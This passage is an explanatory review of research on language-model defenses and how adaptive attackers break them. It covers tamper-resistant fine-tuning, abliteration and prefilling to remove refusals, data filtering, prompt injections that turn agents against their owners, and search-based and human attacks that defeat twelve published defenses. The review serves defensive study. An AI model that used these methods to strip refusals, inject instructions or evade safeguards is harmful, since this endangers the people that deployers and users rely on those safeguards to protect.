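Developers usually express tamper resistance as a number of fine-tuning steps. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, who found that papers introducing defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps. When other researchers attacked the defenses, the best resisted only several hundred steps. Similarly, the early claim for TAR was resistance to up to 5,000 steps, but the updated results show consistent resistance for 500.

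Developers and outside testers report different figures partly because of incentives and effort. Developers may stop looking for attacks once their tests show that a defense works, while outside testers start out trying to break it. The two figures may also measure different things. A developer's figure often describes the longest fine-tuning run that failed to break the defense under certain settings, while an outsider's describes the shortest run that succeeded under the best settings anyone found, so both can be true of the same model.

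The number of steps is also a poor measure of how much computation an attack takes. A step with a batch of 128 examples processes four times as many as a step with a batch of 32, and a step on a large model takes far more computation than one on a small model. Using LoRA also changes the computation per step. Most importantly, the number of steps describes a single run and leaves out the search for settings. In TamperBench, an attacker who needed all 40 trials at 500 steps each would use 20,000 steps to find an attack that others could repeat in 500 by copying the settings.

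## Attacks of a kind the defense left out

The attackers who broke TAR and RepNoise by reshuffling the examples or changing the learning rate were still fine-tuning the model, which the developers had prepared for. In a failure of category, by contrast, the attacker reaches the same goal by a route outside the threat model. Someone who wants a model to stop refusing can fine-tune it, but can also edit its weights directly or write the first words of its reply. A test of single prompts likewise doesn't cover an attacker who spreads a request over a long conversation.

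The two failures need different remedies. A tester can find a damaging setting by searching more widely within the type of attack the defense listed, as Hossain and colleagues did, but searching over learning rates won't find an attack that doesn't use a learning rate.

### A borderline case

Most defenses against harmful fine-tuning assume supervised fine-tuning, in which the attacker supplies harmful requests and the answers the model should learn to give. In *Token Buncher*, Feng, Wei and colleagues (2025) instead used reinforcement learning, in which the attacker supplies only the requests. The model writes its own answers, and a second program rewards the more harmful ones.

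Attacking Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, with reinforcement learning raised the share of HarmBench requests that drew an unsafe answer from 7.75% to 45%. The most effective of three supervised fine-tuning runs raised it to 44% but badly damaged the model, which then solved 49.4% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 89.2% after reinforcement learning and 89.4% before any attack. RepNoise and CTRAP, two defenses designed for supervised fine-tuning, reduced the harmfulness score after reinforcement learning by only 2.7% and 10.1%, respectively. The defense that Feng and colleagues designed for the reinforcement learning attack reduced it by 52.4%.

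An attack can be counted as a new category, rather than a changed setting, if the defenders could not have produced it by changing values in the attack program they already had. By this test, reinforcement learning is a new category for TAR, even though TAR's threat model covers "fine-tuning adversaries" in general, which includes reinforcement learning. TAR's simulated attackers all used supervised fine-tuning, and no choice of data, optimizer or learning rate turns a supervised run into one where the model writes its own answers and is rewarded for them.

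### Removing refusals without fine-tuning

TAR and similar defenses make it harder to teach a model harmful behavior through further training, so they help only if the attacker needs that training. In a paper from May 2026, Kuo and colleagues argue that this unstated assumption is usually false. A pretrained model already contains a great deal of harmful knowledge, and attackers often fine-tune it only to remove its refusals. If they can remove the refusals another way, the defense doesn't stop them.

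Kuo and colleagues tested two well-known attacks that involve no training. Abliteration edits a model's weights to suppress the internal signal that leads it to refuse. Prefilling supplies the opening of a compliant reply, which the model then continues. TAR's threat model covers only fine-tuning. Excluding abliteration is inconsistent with Tamirisa and colleagues' definition of tampering as any attack that directly modifies the weights.

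The experiments covered TAR and SEAM, a "self-destructive" defense that links harmful and ordinary training so that fine-tuning on harmful data ruins the model's general abilities. Kuo and colleagues trained their own versions of both to refuse harmful requests. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three collections of such requests, as the percentage that drew a harmful answer. For abliteration, the researchers tried 96 variants of the edit and counted a request as a success if any variant drew a harmful answer.

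| Requests | Defense | No attack | Prefilling | Abliteration | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | None | 13 | 20 | 85 | 86 |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2 | 6 | 73 | 73 |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5 | 9 | 26 | 28 |
| AdvBench | None | 5 | 10 | 97 | 99 |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0 | 7 | 96 | 88 |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4 | 13 | 62 | 43 |
| HarmBench | None | 7 | 11 | 97 | 98 |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1 | 10 | 93 | 87 |
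| HarmBench | TAR | 29 | 27 | 33 | 38 |

Across these and smaller models, Kuo and colleagues report that attack success rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, the version for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, gives the upper end as 97%. These ranges fit abliteration much better than prefilling, which never added more than nine percentage points on the 8B model. The starting rate was also not below 10% for the TAR model, which answered 29% of the HarmBench requests without any attack, four times as many as the undefended model.

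SEAM gave almost no protection against abliteration. TAR, which had not been trained against this attack, seems to have given a good deal, but the effect may be smaller than it appears. The TAR model scored 47.4% on MMLU, compared with 68.0% for the undefended model, so, as in TamperBench, part of the apparent protection may come from the model being less capable. The figures for TAR also vary within the paper. A separate analysis of the same 96 variants gives 77% on HarmBench instead of 33%. In a later comparison, which used a different automated judge, abliteration succeeded against TAR on 83% of BeaverTails requests instead of 26%.

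Counting a request as a success if any of 96 variants worked is realistic for open weights but overstates what one edit achieves. A single variant chosen at random succeeded against SEAM on 4% to 5% of requests. An attacker who first compared the variants on separate requests and kept the best ten succeeded on 70% to 96%.

A second ICML 2026 paper, *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, found the same weakness in three other models: Qwen3.5-9B, a version of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with a self-destructive safeguard, and SafeLM-1.7B-Instruct, whose developers had built safety into pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from general text. Two families of attacks substantially increased the rate of harmful answers. One combined malicious system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) with prefilling, and the other suppressed refusals in the model's internal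 representations. Anyone who runs a model on their own computer can carry out such attacks without altering the stored weights.

### Does the repair only lengthen the list?

Kuo and colleagues propose a fix called abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which resembles TAR but simulates a different attacker. During training, a program repeatedly abliterates the current model, measures how well the edited copy predicts harmful text, and adjusts the original weights so that the copy predicts it badly. On BeaverTails, ART cut abliteration's success rate from 93% to 49% for Gemma3-1B, a small open-weight model from Google, and from 99% to 65% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Fine-tuning the Llama model still succeeded about 77% of the time, the same as without ART.

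For the most part, then, ART adds protection against only one more family of attacks. A developer who wants protection against both fine-tuning and abliteration has to train against both, and even with TAR and ART together, fine-tuning succeeded 43% of the time and abliteration 67%. ART does show some signs of a wider benefit. It reduced prefilling's success on Gemma from 20% to 5%, although its training included no prefilling. However, the model also went from refusing no harmless requests to refusing 11% of them, so part of that improvement may come from refusing more of everything.

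ART also trains against only one of several abliteration methods. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared such methods on older and newer releases of open-weight models and found that removing refusals had not become uniformly harder.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* recommends testing at three levels before release: prompts, internal representations and weights. This is still a list, but of places where an attacker can intervene, which change far less often than attack methods do. A developer who worked through it would have to ask what happens when someone changes the weights without training, even if no one had yet published a way to do so.

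### Leaving the knowledge out

Some attacks work by drawing out what a model already knows, so a developer can try to keep it from learning the dangerous parts. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this for biology that could help someone build a weapon. Their approach depends mainly on a list of topics and much less on a list of attacks. An attacker who removes the model's refusals gains little if the model has no useful answer to give.

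The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. The filter first searched each document for technical terms from a blocklist. The stricter version dropped every document with at least two of them, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training set. The milder version did the same for the main set, but in the last phase of training it passed flagged documents to a classifier, which let the harmless ones through. That cut the share of documents removed in that phase from 9.36% to 4.96%. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

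They tested the models' knowledge with the biosecurity questions from WMDP, after removing those that other models could answer from the options alone. On the original set, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, well above chance. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models scored at about chance.

The filtered models resisted fine-tuning on related biology texts for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as defenses added after pretraining withstood in the same study. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not bring the knowledge back either, although it quickly undid Circuit Breakers. But on multiple-choice questions, a combination of Circuit Breakers and latent adversarial training held up better than filtering against attacks on internal activations.

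An attacker can also supply the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given each question with the abstract that answered it. Adding Circuit Breakers prevented this, but no defense they tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. The researchers point out that a model that needs the abstract may offer limited help, because a person who can search for the right passage can also read it. That is less reassuring if the model can combine many passages that the person would not understand.

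Fine-tuning is another way to supply the knowledge. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that undoing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100 in computation for someone who already has suitable text. Getting that text may be the main obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP questions and datasets cost more than $200,000 to make, even though they cover only harmless proxies for dangerous knowledge.

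Maiwald and colleagues filtered viral proteins out of the training data for protein sequence models with up to three billion weights. The larger models became clearly worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but kept their performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences, which came from a public database, restored the lost performance for about $80 even in the largest model. Developers who rely on filtering therefore also assume that attackers do not have the removed data.

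Developers can make unwanted knowledge even harder to restore by working against it throughout pretraining. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They filtered out medical documents and then, at regular intervals during pretraining, used some of them to adjust the weights so that the model predicted medical text less well. A model with one billion weights then needed training on 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to match an unfiltered model's predictions of such papers, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The 20-fold increase is impressive, but 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the amount of text used in pretraining.

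Filtering also works better against some harms, such as recipes for weapons, than against others, such as harassment. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply, which a model can pick up almost anywhere in its training data. This would also fit SafeLM's weakness in *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*.

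### Harm to the agent's owner

A threat model can also omit a victim. Tests of AI agents often assume a user who directs the agent to harm other people. In *Owner-Harm*, Zhang and Jiang (2026) argue that these tests neglect harm to the agent's owner, the person or organization that deploys it and gives it access to accounts and files. They define eight categories of such harm, including leaked passwords, destroyed files, hijacking by an outsider, and consequential actions taken without the required approval. They compare four existing frameworks and report that none covers the disclosure of sensitive business relationships, such as client lists or merger talks.

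Nous checks an agent's actions before they take effect. It combines 46 fixed rules with a language model that judges unclear cases, and it inspects files and sequences of actions afterwards. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of crimes against third parties, Nous detected all 176 harmful scenarios and raised no false alarms on 176 harmless ones. On AgentDojo, where prompt injections turn an agent against the people it works for, Nous blocked only 4 of 27 attacks, or 14.8%. With so few attacks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 33%.

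The origin of the fixed rules may explain this difference better than the omitted victim does. Zhang and Jiang derived the rules from AgentHarm, where agents run scripts and read files, so the perfect score there comes partly from testing the rules on familiar material. The agents in AgentDojo send money and email, and the rules alone blocked only one of the 27 attacks. An ordinary language model with a short instruction to flag harmful actions detected 62.7% of the harmful AgentHarm scenarios and 59.3% of the AgentDojo attacks. Zhang and Jiang conclude that harm to owners is not inherently harder to recognize and that the rules failed because they depended on the names of particular tools.

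That explanation is plausible, but the ordinary model had an advantage in the comparison. On AgentDojo, the ordinary model read the injected instruction, while Nous had to judge the agent's actions, which can look like normal business. The two benchmarks also differ in the victim, the attacker's route and the available tools, so comparing them cannot show how much each difference matters. Nous did better on 300 owner-harm scenarios that Zhang and Jiang wrote, detecting 85.3%. They treat this result as diagnostic only, because they wrote the scenarios after tuning the system and one of them labeled every case.

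Part of their argument does not depend on experiments. Forwarding an email to a certain address is harmless if the owner trusts the recipient and harmful if not. A filter that sees only the action must treat both cases the same way, so it will be wrong in one of them. The argument is sound, but it does not show how often such cases occur.

Zhang and Jiang extend this idea into a broader account of why defenses fail on new kinds of attack. They define how well a defense D covers an attack *a* as

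Cover(D, a) = |E(a) ∩ Ω(D)| / |E(a)|,

where E(a) is the set of facts needed to recognize the attack as harmful and Ω(D) the set of facts that the defense can actually use. If recognizing a fraudulent payment takes three facts (the amount, the recipient and what the user asked for) and the defense can use two of them, coverage is two thirds. They assume that detection never gets worse as coverage rises. They call this a conceptual framework, not a formal theory, and nothing in it has the force of a theorem.

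Zhang and Jiang tested two predictions from the framework on 12 AgentDojo tasks and 15 AgentHarm scenarios. One was that giving Nous the user's goal would help it detect attacks, but detection fell from 14.8% to 8.3%, or one task in 12. They suggest that Nous had the information but could not use it, because nothing in its design compared the goal with the action. That may be right, but it makes the framework hard to refute. Unless someone can establish in advance which facts a defense can use, the same explanation could fit any case where more information doesn't help.

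The other prediction was that the ordinary language model would develop a gap like Nous's if it saw only the tool and its settings. As predicted, its detection rate fell to 30.0% on AgentHarm and 8.3% on AgentDojo. But these rates came from small samples, while the rates with full context came from the complete benchmarks, so some of the difference may be due to which cases the samples included.

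Zhang and Jiang recommend that future benchmarks give each defense a description of what the owner has, whom they trust and which actions they have authorized. An owner can probably write this description more easily than a list of possible attacks. Zhang and Jiang estimate that a defense able to compare the user's goal with the agent's action could block 40% to 60% of the AgentDojo attacks, but they have not built one.

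## Attackers who adapt to the defense

A developer can cover every known category of attack and still face people who study the finished defense and search it for gaps. Because these people respond to the defense, the distribution Q of attackers who arrive after release depends on θ, and the average loss becomes

E[ℓ(θ, a)], with *a* drawn from Q(θ).

### Who moves second

This is a game in two stages. The developer chooses θ and releases the model, and the attacker then examines it and chooses *a*. If the attacker always finds the most effective attack, the lowest success rate the developer can achieve is

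min over θ of max over *a* of ℓ(θ, a).

A test on static attacks reverses the order. The attacks exist first, and the developer can adjust θ until it stops them, so the test result is closer to

max over *a* of min over θ of ℓ(θ, a).

This value can never exceed the other, because the player who moves second can respond to the first player's choice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has three possible defenses against two attack families:

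| Defense | Rephrasing succeeds | Role-play succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 60% |
| B | 60% | 1% |
| C | 25% | 25% |

If attackers had to commit first, the developer could pick the matching defense and limit their success rate to 1%. When the developer commits first, an attacker who picks the right family succeeds 60% of the time against either A or B, so C is the best choice, with a 25% success rate for attackers. A developer who tests only on old rephrased requests will choose A and report a 1% success rate.

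How well attackers can respond depends on what they know about the defense. In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if everything about it except the key is public, a principle Claude Shannon later put as "the enemy knows the system". The principle makes sense because designs leak, and a leaked key is much easier to replace than a leaked design. Most defenses for language models have nothing that works like a key, so under Kerckhoffs's principle they have to withstand an attacker who knows how they work. *AISA* and *Breaking the Assumptions* instead assume an attacker who does not know the defense.

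### Hardened against one opponent

R2D2, the model trained on GCG strings throughout, was an early example of a defense that failed once attackers looked at how it worked. In earlier tests, GCG had succeeded against it 6% of the time. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025) reasoned in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, first released in 2024, that R2D2 had learned to refuse one prompt structure, a request followed by an optimized string. Their standard template kept that structure and succeeded on 8% of 50 requests, or 12% with an optimized string. They then switched to a prompt that gives the model an example of the unwanted behavior to imitate, which succeeded on 90% of the requests, and on all of them with an optimized string.

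The prompt that broke R2D2 was less effective on other models, such as Llama-2-Chat. OpenAI's GPT-4o resisted the standard template completely, but a version rewritten for it succeeded 72% of the time. Andriushchenko and colleagues conclude that no single attack method works well enough across models, and that testing with even a large suite of static attacks can greatly overestimate robustness.

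The board game Go is a clearer test, because a win is unambiguous and the attacker can make only legal moves. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human. Researchers nevertheless trained an adversary that beat a 2022 version in 97% of games by getting it to misjudge a group of stones arranged in a ring. The adversary was otherwise so weak that amateurs could beat it. KataGo's developer then added such positions to the program's training.

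In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found that the hardened Go program never lost to the original adversary. When they trained that adversary further against the hardened program, its win rate rose to 92%, using 8% of the computation that had gone into the defense. The new strategy was a slight variant of the old one. Another adversary won 91% of its games by exploiting an unrelated weakness, in which the program needlessly gave away two stones.

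In another defense, an adversary and the program took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The final program beat all eight earlier adversaries almost every time. But a newly trained adversary won 81% of games against it with less than 5% of the program's training computation, again by attacking a ring of stones. The nine rounds helped somewhat, since this adversary won only 4% of games when the program searched eight times as deeply before each move. However, the ninth adversary of the series still won 42% of games when the program searched far more deeply than that.

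Tseng and colleagues note that defending against any one fixed attack took little computation. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them, which limited how many the Go program could learn from. The Go results are not direct evidence about jailbreaks, but Go should be easier to defend, since the program was already superhuman and did not have to stay helpful.

### Twelve defenses against four kinds of attacker

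The most extensive test of this kind for language models is the one that Nasr and colleagues released in October 2025 and published at USENIX Security 2026, a computer security conference. They attacked 12 defenses of four types:

- Prompting defenses add text to the prompt. Spotlighting marks which text to trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds wording optimized to resist jailbreaks.
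- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign change the model through training.
- Protect AI's detector, Prompt Guard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters.
- Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden check. Data Sentinel tests whether a model can still repeat a secret string after reading the suspect text. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless task in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions.

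All the attackers repeatedly proposed candidates, scored the results, kept the best and revised them. The gradient attacker was GCG, used only against RPO. The reinforcement learning attacker was a language model that read a description of the defense, made five attempts per session and updated its weights according to the scores. In the search attack, a language model rewrote the most promising earlier injections and a second model rated the results from 1 to 10, for up to 800 queries. The human attackers were more than 500 participants in an online competition.

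The search attacker targeted eight of the defenses on 80 AgentDojo scenarios. All figures in the table are percentages except the median number of queries before the first success. The agents ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, except in the tests of Meta SecAlign, which is itself a model.

| Defense | Static attack | Search attack | Median queries | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 13 | 74 |
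| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 14 | 75 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 14 | 73 |
| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 30 | 39 |
| Prompt Guard | 26 | 94 | 21 | 72 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 46 | 39 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 22 | 59 |
| MELON | 0 | 89 | 20 | 58 |
| Meta SecAlign | 5 | 96 | 37 | 73 |

These figures come from the paper's appendix, which separates the results by model. The main text instead gives the static attack success rate against Meta SecAlign as 2%, the figure its developers reported. It also gives rates as low as 1% for static attacks against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, but the appendix shows rates that low only on models that already resisted the static attack without either defense.

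The other four defenses did no better. Reinforcement learning attacks on RPO succeeded 98% of the time, and GCG attacks on it succeeded 96% of the time. Circuit Breakers, which had cut average attack success to 3.8% in its developers' tests on Llama-3-8B, failed on every HarmBench request, and StruQ failed in every case tested. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker made the model perform a different task from the one the user had set, with over 80% accuracy and without triggering the check.

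The successful injections rarely looked like attacks. Many presented the harmful action as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted, so reminding the agent of the user's request did not help. Against StruQ and Meta SecAlign, the attacker usually imitated the system's own instructions.

Against MELON on Llama-3.3-70B, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about the defense. When the attacker had full knowledge of the design, the search soon found injections that behaved differently in the two runs, and the success rate rose to 95%.

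Nasr and colleagues say that the prompting defenses add no robustness over an undefended model. Their table mostly supports this, but on GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, Spotlighting lowered the search attack's success rate from 75% to 47%. PIGuard lowered it by 26 to 39 points on all four models tested, but also lowered the share of ordinary tasks completed by 19 to 35 points. Results vary a good deal between searches, and each scenario was searched only once. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, three of the defenses barely reduced the success of even the static attack, so the defenses started out weaker than the usual summary suggests, in which attack success rises from near zero to above 90%.

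Automated search and human participants attacked the same 29 combinations of scenario, defense and model. The search succeeded on 69% of them, and the participants together succeeded on all 29. This comparison favors the humans, because up to 500 people tried each combination and the search ran once. Of the three participants who attempted every combination, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

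### Adaptation or more attempts

An adaptive attacker usually also gets more attempts than a static one, so a higher success rate does not by itself show that adapting helped. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) presents a benchmark that can separate the effect of adapting from the effect of extra attempts. In each of its 21 scenarios, a language model tries to make another model break a rule, such as by revealing a password or accepting a paper because of a forged review score. The attacker has up to 15 rounds and sees all earlier replies, while the defender starts afresh each round.

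Three models from 2025 and 2026 played both attacker and defender in 945 contests. In the first round, attacks succeeded 0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 and 1.0% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Over 15 rounds, the rates rose to 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%, respectively, and were still climbing at the end. Jain and colleagues' abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 gives a slightly higher range, 8.3% to 19.0%.

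Repetition could explain much of the increase for Gemini, since an attack with a 1% chance of success will work at least once in 15 independent attempts about 14% of the time. The researchers also revised their scenarios to let successful attacks emerge over several rounds, which makes a low first-round rate more likely. Their control experiment is better evidence of adaptation. On three scenarios, an attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, while one that also had 15 attempts but no record of them won none.

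Memory also helped the defender in another experiment, where attackers won 57.4% of contests against a defender that started afresh and 31.5% against one that kept the whole conversation. When the researchers adjusted the attacker's instructions to suit the longer conversation, the attacker's success rate fell further, to 14.8%. An attacker who can open a new session at will, as most chatbot users can, avoids this disadvantage.

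The models had different weaknesses. Claude Opus 4.6 gave away the password in 30 of 60 follow-up contests, compared with 6 for GPT-5.4 and 3 for Gemini. Gemini accepted the forged score in 26 of 60, compared with none for Claude and one for GPT-5.4. An attacker who tries both methods will find whichever weakness a model has, but if a test suite includes only one method, the models' ranking will depend on which one it is.

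### Do real attacks always fall outside a static set?

Nasr and colleagues argue that real attacks will "inevitably be out of distribution", and that success on a static test therefore gives only a false sense of security. Their argument depends on four premises, some of them implicit.

Adversarial training and filters that learn from known attacks rely on a model to generalize from examples. Defenses enforced by ordinary software do not need this generalization. Some agents, for example, plan all their actions before reading any untrusted text, so an injection cannot add a new one. Nasr and colleagues left such defenses out of their tests because the attack would be certain to fail in most of their scenarios, though they point out that the approach suits only some tasks. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an adaptive attacker eventually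 broke every defense that relied on the model to protect itself, while a check on outgoing text in application code leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. That check protected specific secrets, and a developer can't write a similar rule for all dangerous advice. Defenses outside the model also need adaptive tests, but *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that they mostly have not had them.

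No dataset can contain every prompt, so some attacks will always fall outside it. A defense that has learned to recognize the purpose of a request might still stop those attacks, even if nobody had thought of their wording.

Attackers who adapt have good reason to use attacks that are missing from the dataset, because the defense already stops the ones in it. People who copy prompts from a forum may not do this, and Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

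An attacker who can retry needs only one gap in a defense. A program that recognizes 95% of handwritten digits is useful because people don't deliberately write the digits it misreads. But if a defense stops 95% of attacks, an attacker who can retry will concentrate on the other 5%. This premise is weaker where each failed attempt has serious consequences for the attacker, such as the company closing the account.

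Together, the premises show that a low success rate for static attacks puts no upper limit on an adaptive attacker's success rate. The word "inevitably" is too strong when applied to all attackers. A high success rate for static attacks is still informative, because a defense that fails against old attacks is unlikely to do better against new ones.

The source of the attacks also affects how much a static test underestimates the danger. Jain and colleagues recorded 62 successful attacks and replayed them unchanged. The attacks worked again in 67.2% of trials against the same model but in only 11.8% against the other two models. A public dataset of attacks that worked on older models is therefore a much weaker test than the attacks' past success would suggest.

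The gap also varies with the adaptive attacker. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) retested several of the same defenses on two small models. On Qwen3-4B, the highest attack success rate averaged 21.7% across defenses with static attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones, a gap of 20.1 points. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gap was 11.5 points. Both gaps are far smaller than most of those Nasr and colleagues found.

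### How much an attacker can spend

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a large amount of computing power, because they wanted to know whether the defenses work, not how hard they are to break, and because security research normally gives the attacker ample resources. Developers may object that few real attackers have that much computing power, and that a defense which stops everyone else is worth having. The researchers do accept defenses that rely on the amount of computation an attack needs, as encryption does, but only if that amount exceeds what current technology can deliver. This excludes a defense that a cluster of processors can break in 24 hours.

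This settles whether a defense is secure in the cryptographer's sense, but not whether it reduces harm, which depends on how many attackers have the resources to carry out the attack. The researchers' measurements are a better answer to this objection than their principle. In the scenarios where search succeeded, the median number of queries ranged from 13 to 110 across all defenses and models. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard raised the median from 13 to 46, a real increase but too small to deter an attacker with a few hours to spare.

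Attackers also need less skill than they used to. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* describes ordinary AI coding assistants that read the code of three defenses, including Data Sentinel and MELON, worked out their hidden prompts and assumptions, and wrote attacks that raised success rates by as much as 50% to 60%.

The budget matters more for the newest models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026) reported that attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model it tested, succeeded 34% of the time at the largest query budget and 13% of the time with 150 queries. A company that can detect and block accounts after 150 suspicious queries could therefore prevent more than half of the successful attacks. Measured success rates also depend on how strong the attack is. In a comparison on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, an existing adaptive attack succeeded in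 two, while a new one succeeded in six with just 25 queries.

### Training attacker and defender together

If Q depends on θ, a developer can try to model that dependence by training an attacker alongside the defender. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, November 2026) builds on an earlier method called MAGIC, in which one language model, the attacker, rewrites requests and another, the defender, learns to answer them safely. The two take turns updating. In the game's ideal equilibrium, the defender replies safely to anything the attacker writes. Real training stops well short of this because the attacker settles on a few tricks that work and the defender forgets how to handle tricks the attacker has given up.

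DACE addresses the attacker's narrowness with a grid of 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles of attack, which makes 120 cells. The attacker earns a bonus of

max(0, gain from this attack / largest possible gain),

where the gain is the increase in the entropy of the archive, a measure of how evenly its attacks are spread over the cells. An attack in the emptiest cell earns the full bonus of 1, and one in a crowded cell earns little or nothing, however original its wording.

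To prevent forgetting, DACE keeps successful attacks and replays them to the defender. It estimates the current threat from each as

(1 + s) / (2 + s + f),

where *s* and *f* count the attack's successes and failures. A new attack with one success starts at 2/3. Both counts shrink by 10% each round, so old evidence gradually loses its weight. The program draws attacks partly at random, favoring those with high or uncertain estimates, and deletes an attack only after enough failures. Both parts contribute. Without the bonus, the attacker covered only 34.7% of the grid, and without the replays, early attacks succeeded 3.4 times as often.

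The table shows the percentage of HarmBench requests on which each test attack succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. AutoDAN-Turbo builds a library of strategies as it attacks. X-Teaming spreads a request over a conversation and counts as successful if any of ten plans works.

| Test attack | Undefended | MAGIC | DACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 43.9 | 11.3 | 10.3 |
| PAIR | 44.4 | 25.3 | 17.8 |
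| TAP | 63.8 | 35.6 | 33.4 |
| AutoDAN | 47.8 | 24.4 | 22.2 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 75.0 | 54.7 | 42.8 |
| X-Teaming (many turns) | 94.9 | 85.4 | 79.1 |

DACE lowered the success rate of all six attacks compared with the undefended model, and the model still answered 94.0% of the harmless XSTest requests, the same share as before. The gains were larger on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where PAIR's success rate fell from 37.2% to 7.2%. The improvement was proportionally smallest in multi-turn conversations, which were unlike anything in training.

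The defender resisted the attacker it had trained with much better than it resisted outside attackers. In cross-tests, the DACE attacker succeeded less than 4% of the time against the defender from the same round, while AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 42.8% of requests. The DACE attacker was more effective against four models that had not trained with it, averaging a 67.7% success rate. Similarly, the hardened Go program resisted every adversary it had trained with but lost to a new one.

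Most of the test attacks adapt in a limited way by revising their prompts after seeing the model's replies, but they are general-purpose programs that nobody modified for DACE. Yu and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows the grid and looks for styles outside it, which is the kind of attacker Kerckhoffs's principle calls for.

### Patching after each new attack

Developers who control access to a model can also accept that some attacks will succeed and try to respond quickly. The game then has more than two stages, and the developer's goal is to limit the harm attackers do between finding a method and having it blocked. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael et al., 2024) tests whether a filter can learn to block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. A language model writes up to 1,000 variations on each observed jailbreak, applied to different harmful requests. The filter then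 trains on these variations together with ordinary prompts.

The researchers tested six attack strategies, including PAIR, ciphers, gradually escalating conversations and prompts filled with many examples of compliance. They also tested a variant of each that the filter had not seen, such as Morse code in place of a simpler cipher. Given one example of each strategy, the best method reduced the success rate of the same strategies more than 240-fold and that of the unseen variants more than 15-fold, averaged over three models. Average attack success after patching was about 1.3% with generated variations of the examples and 12% without them. Refusals of ordinary prompts rose only slightly, but the filter had trained on prompts from the same collection.

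The 15-fold reduction is encouraging because attackers often respond to a patch by modifying attacks that worked before. But the researchers fixed the variants in advance, so no attacker searched for a way around the patched filter. The test was therefore static by the standard of the two-stage game, although the method is meant for adaptive attackers. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how the patching works may be able to design attacks that exploit it.

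The method also requires the developer to notice the first successful attack. The experiment assumed that a later review would identify every harmful reply, which is optimistic when attackers hide their purpose. Even a fast patch comes too late if a single reply can do serious damage, so Peng and colleagues recommend the method mainly where each failure is minor or an attacker needs to use the model for a long time. The method does not protect open-weight models, because the developer cannot patch copies that other people run.

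## Red teams as samples of attackers

Fast patching depends on someone noticing the first successful attack, so developers also pay red teams to find attacks before outsiders do. A red team is a sample of attackers. If a company invites 200 security researchers and pays them for each success, the results apply to researchers who accept such invitations. The results apply to a criminal group or a curious student only to the extent that they would attack in similar ways, with similar skill and patience.

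### What a test without successes shows

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. The value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5% is the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

This formula gives the earlier bound of about 1% for 300 failed attempts. The bound holds only for attempts from the same population as those 300. Even at a 1% success rate, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

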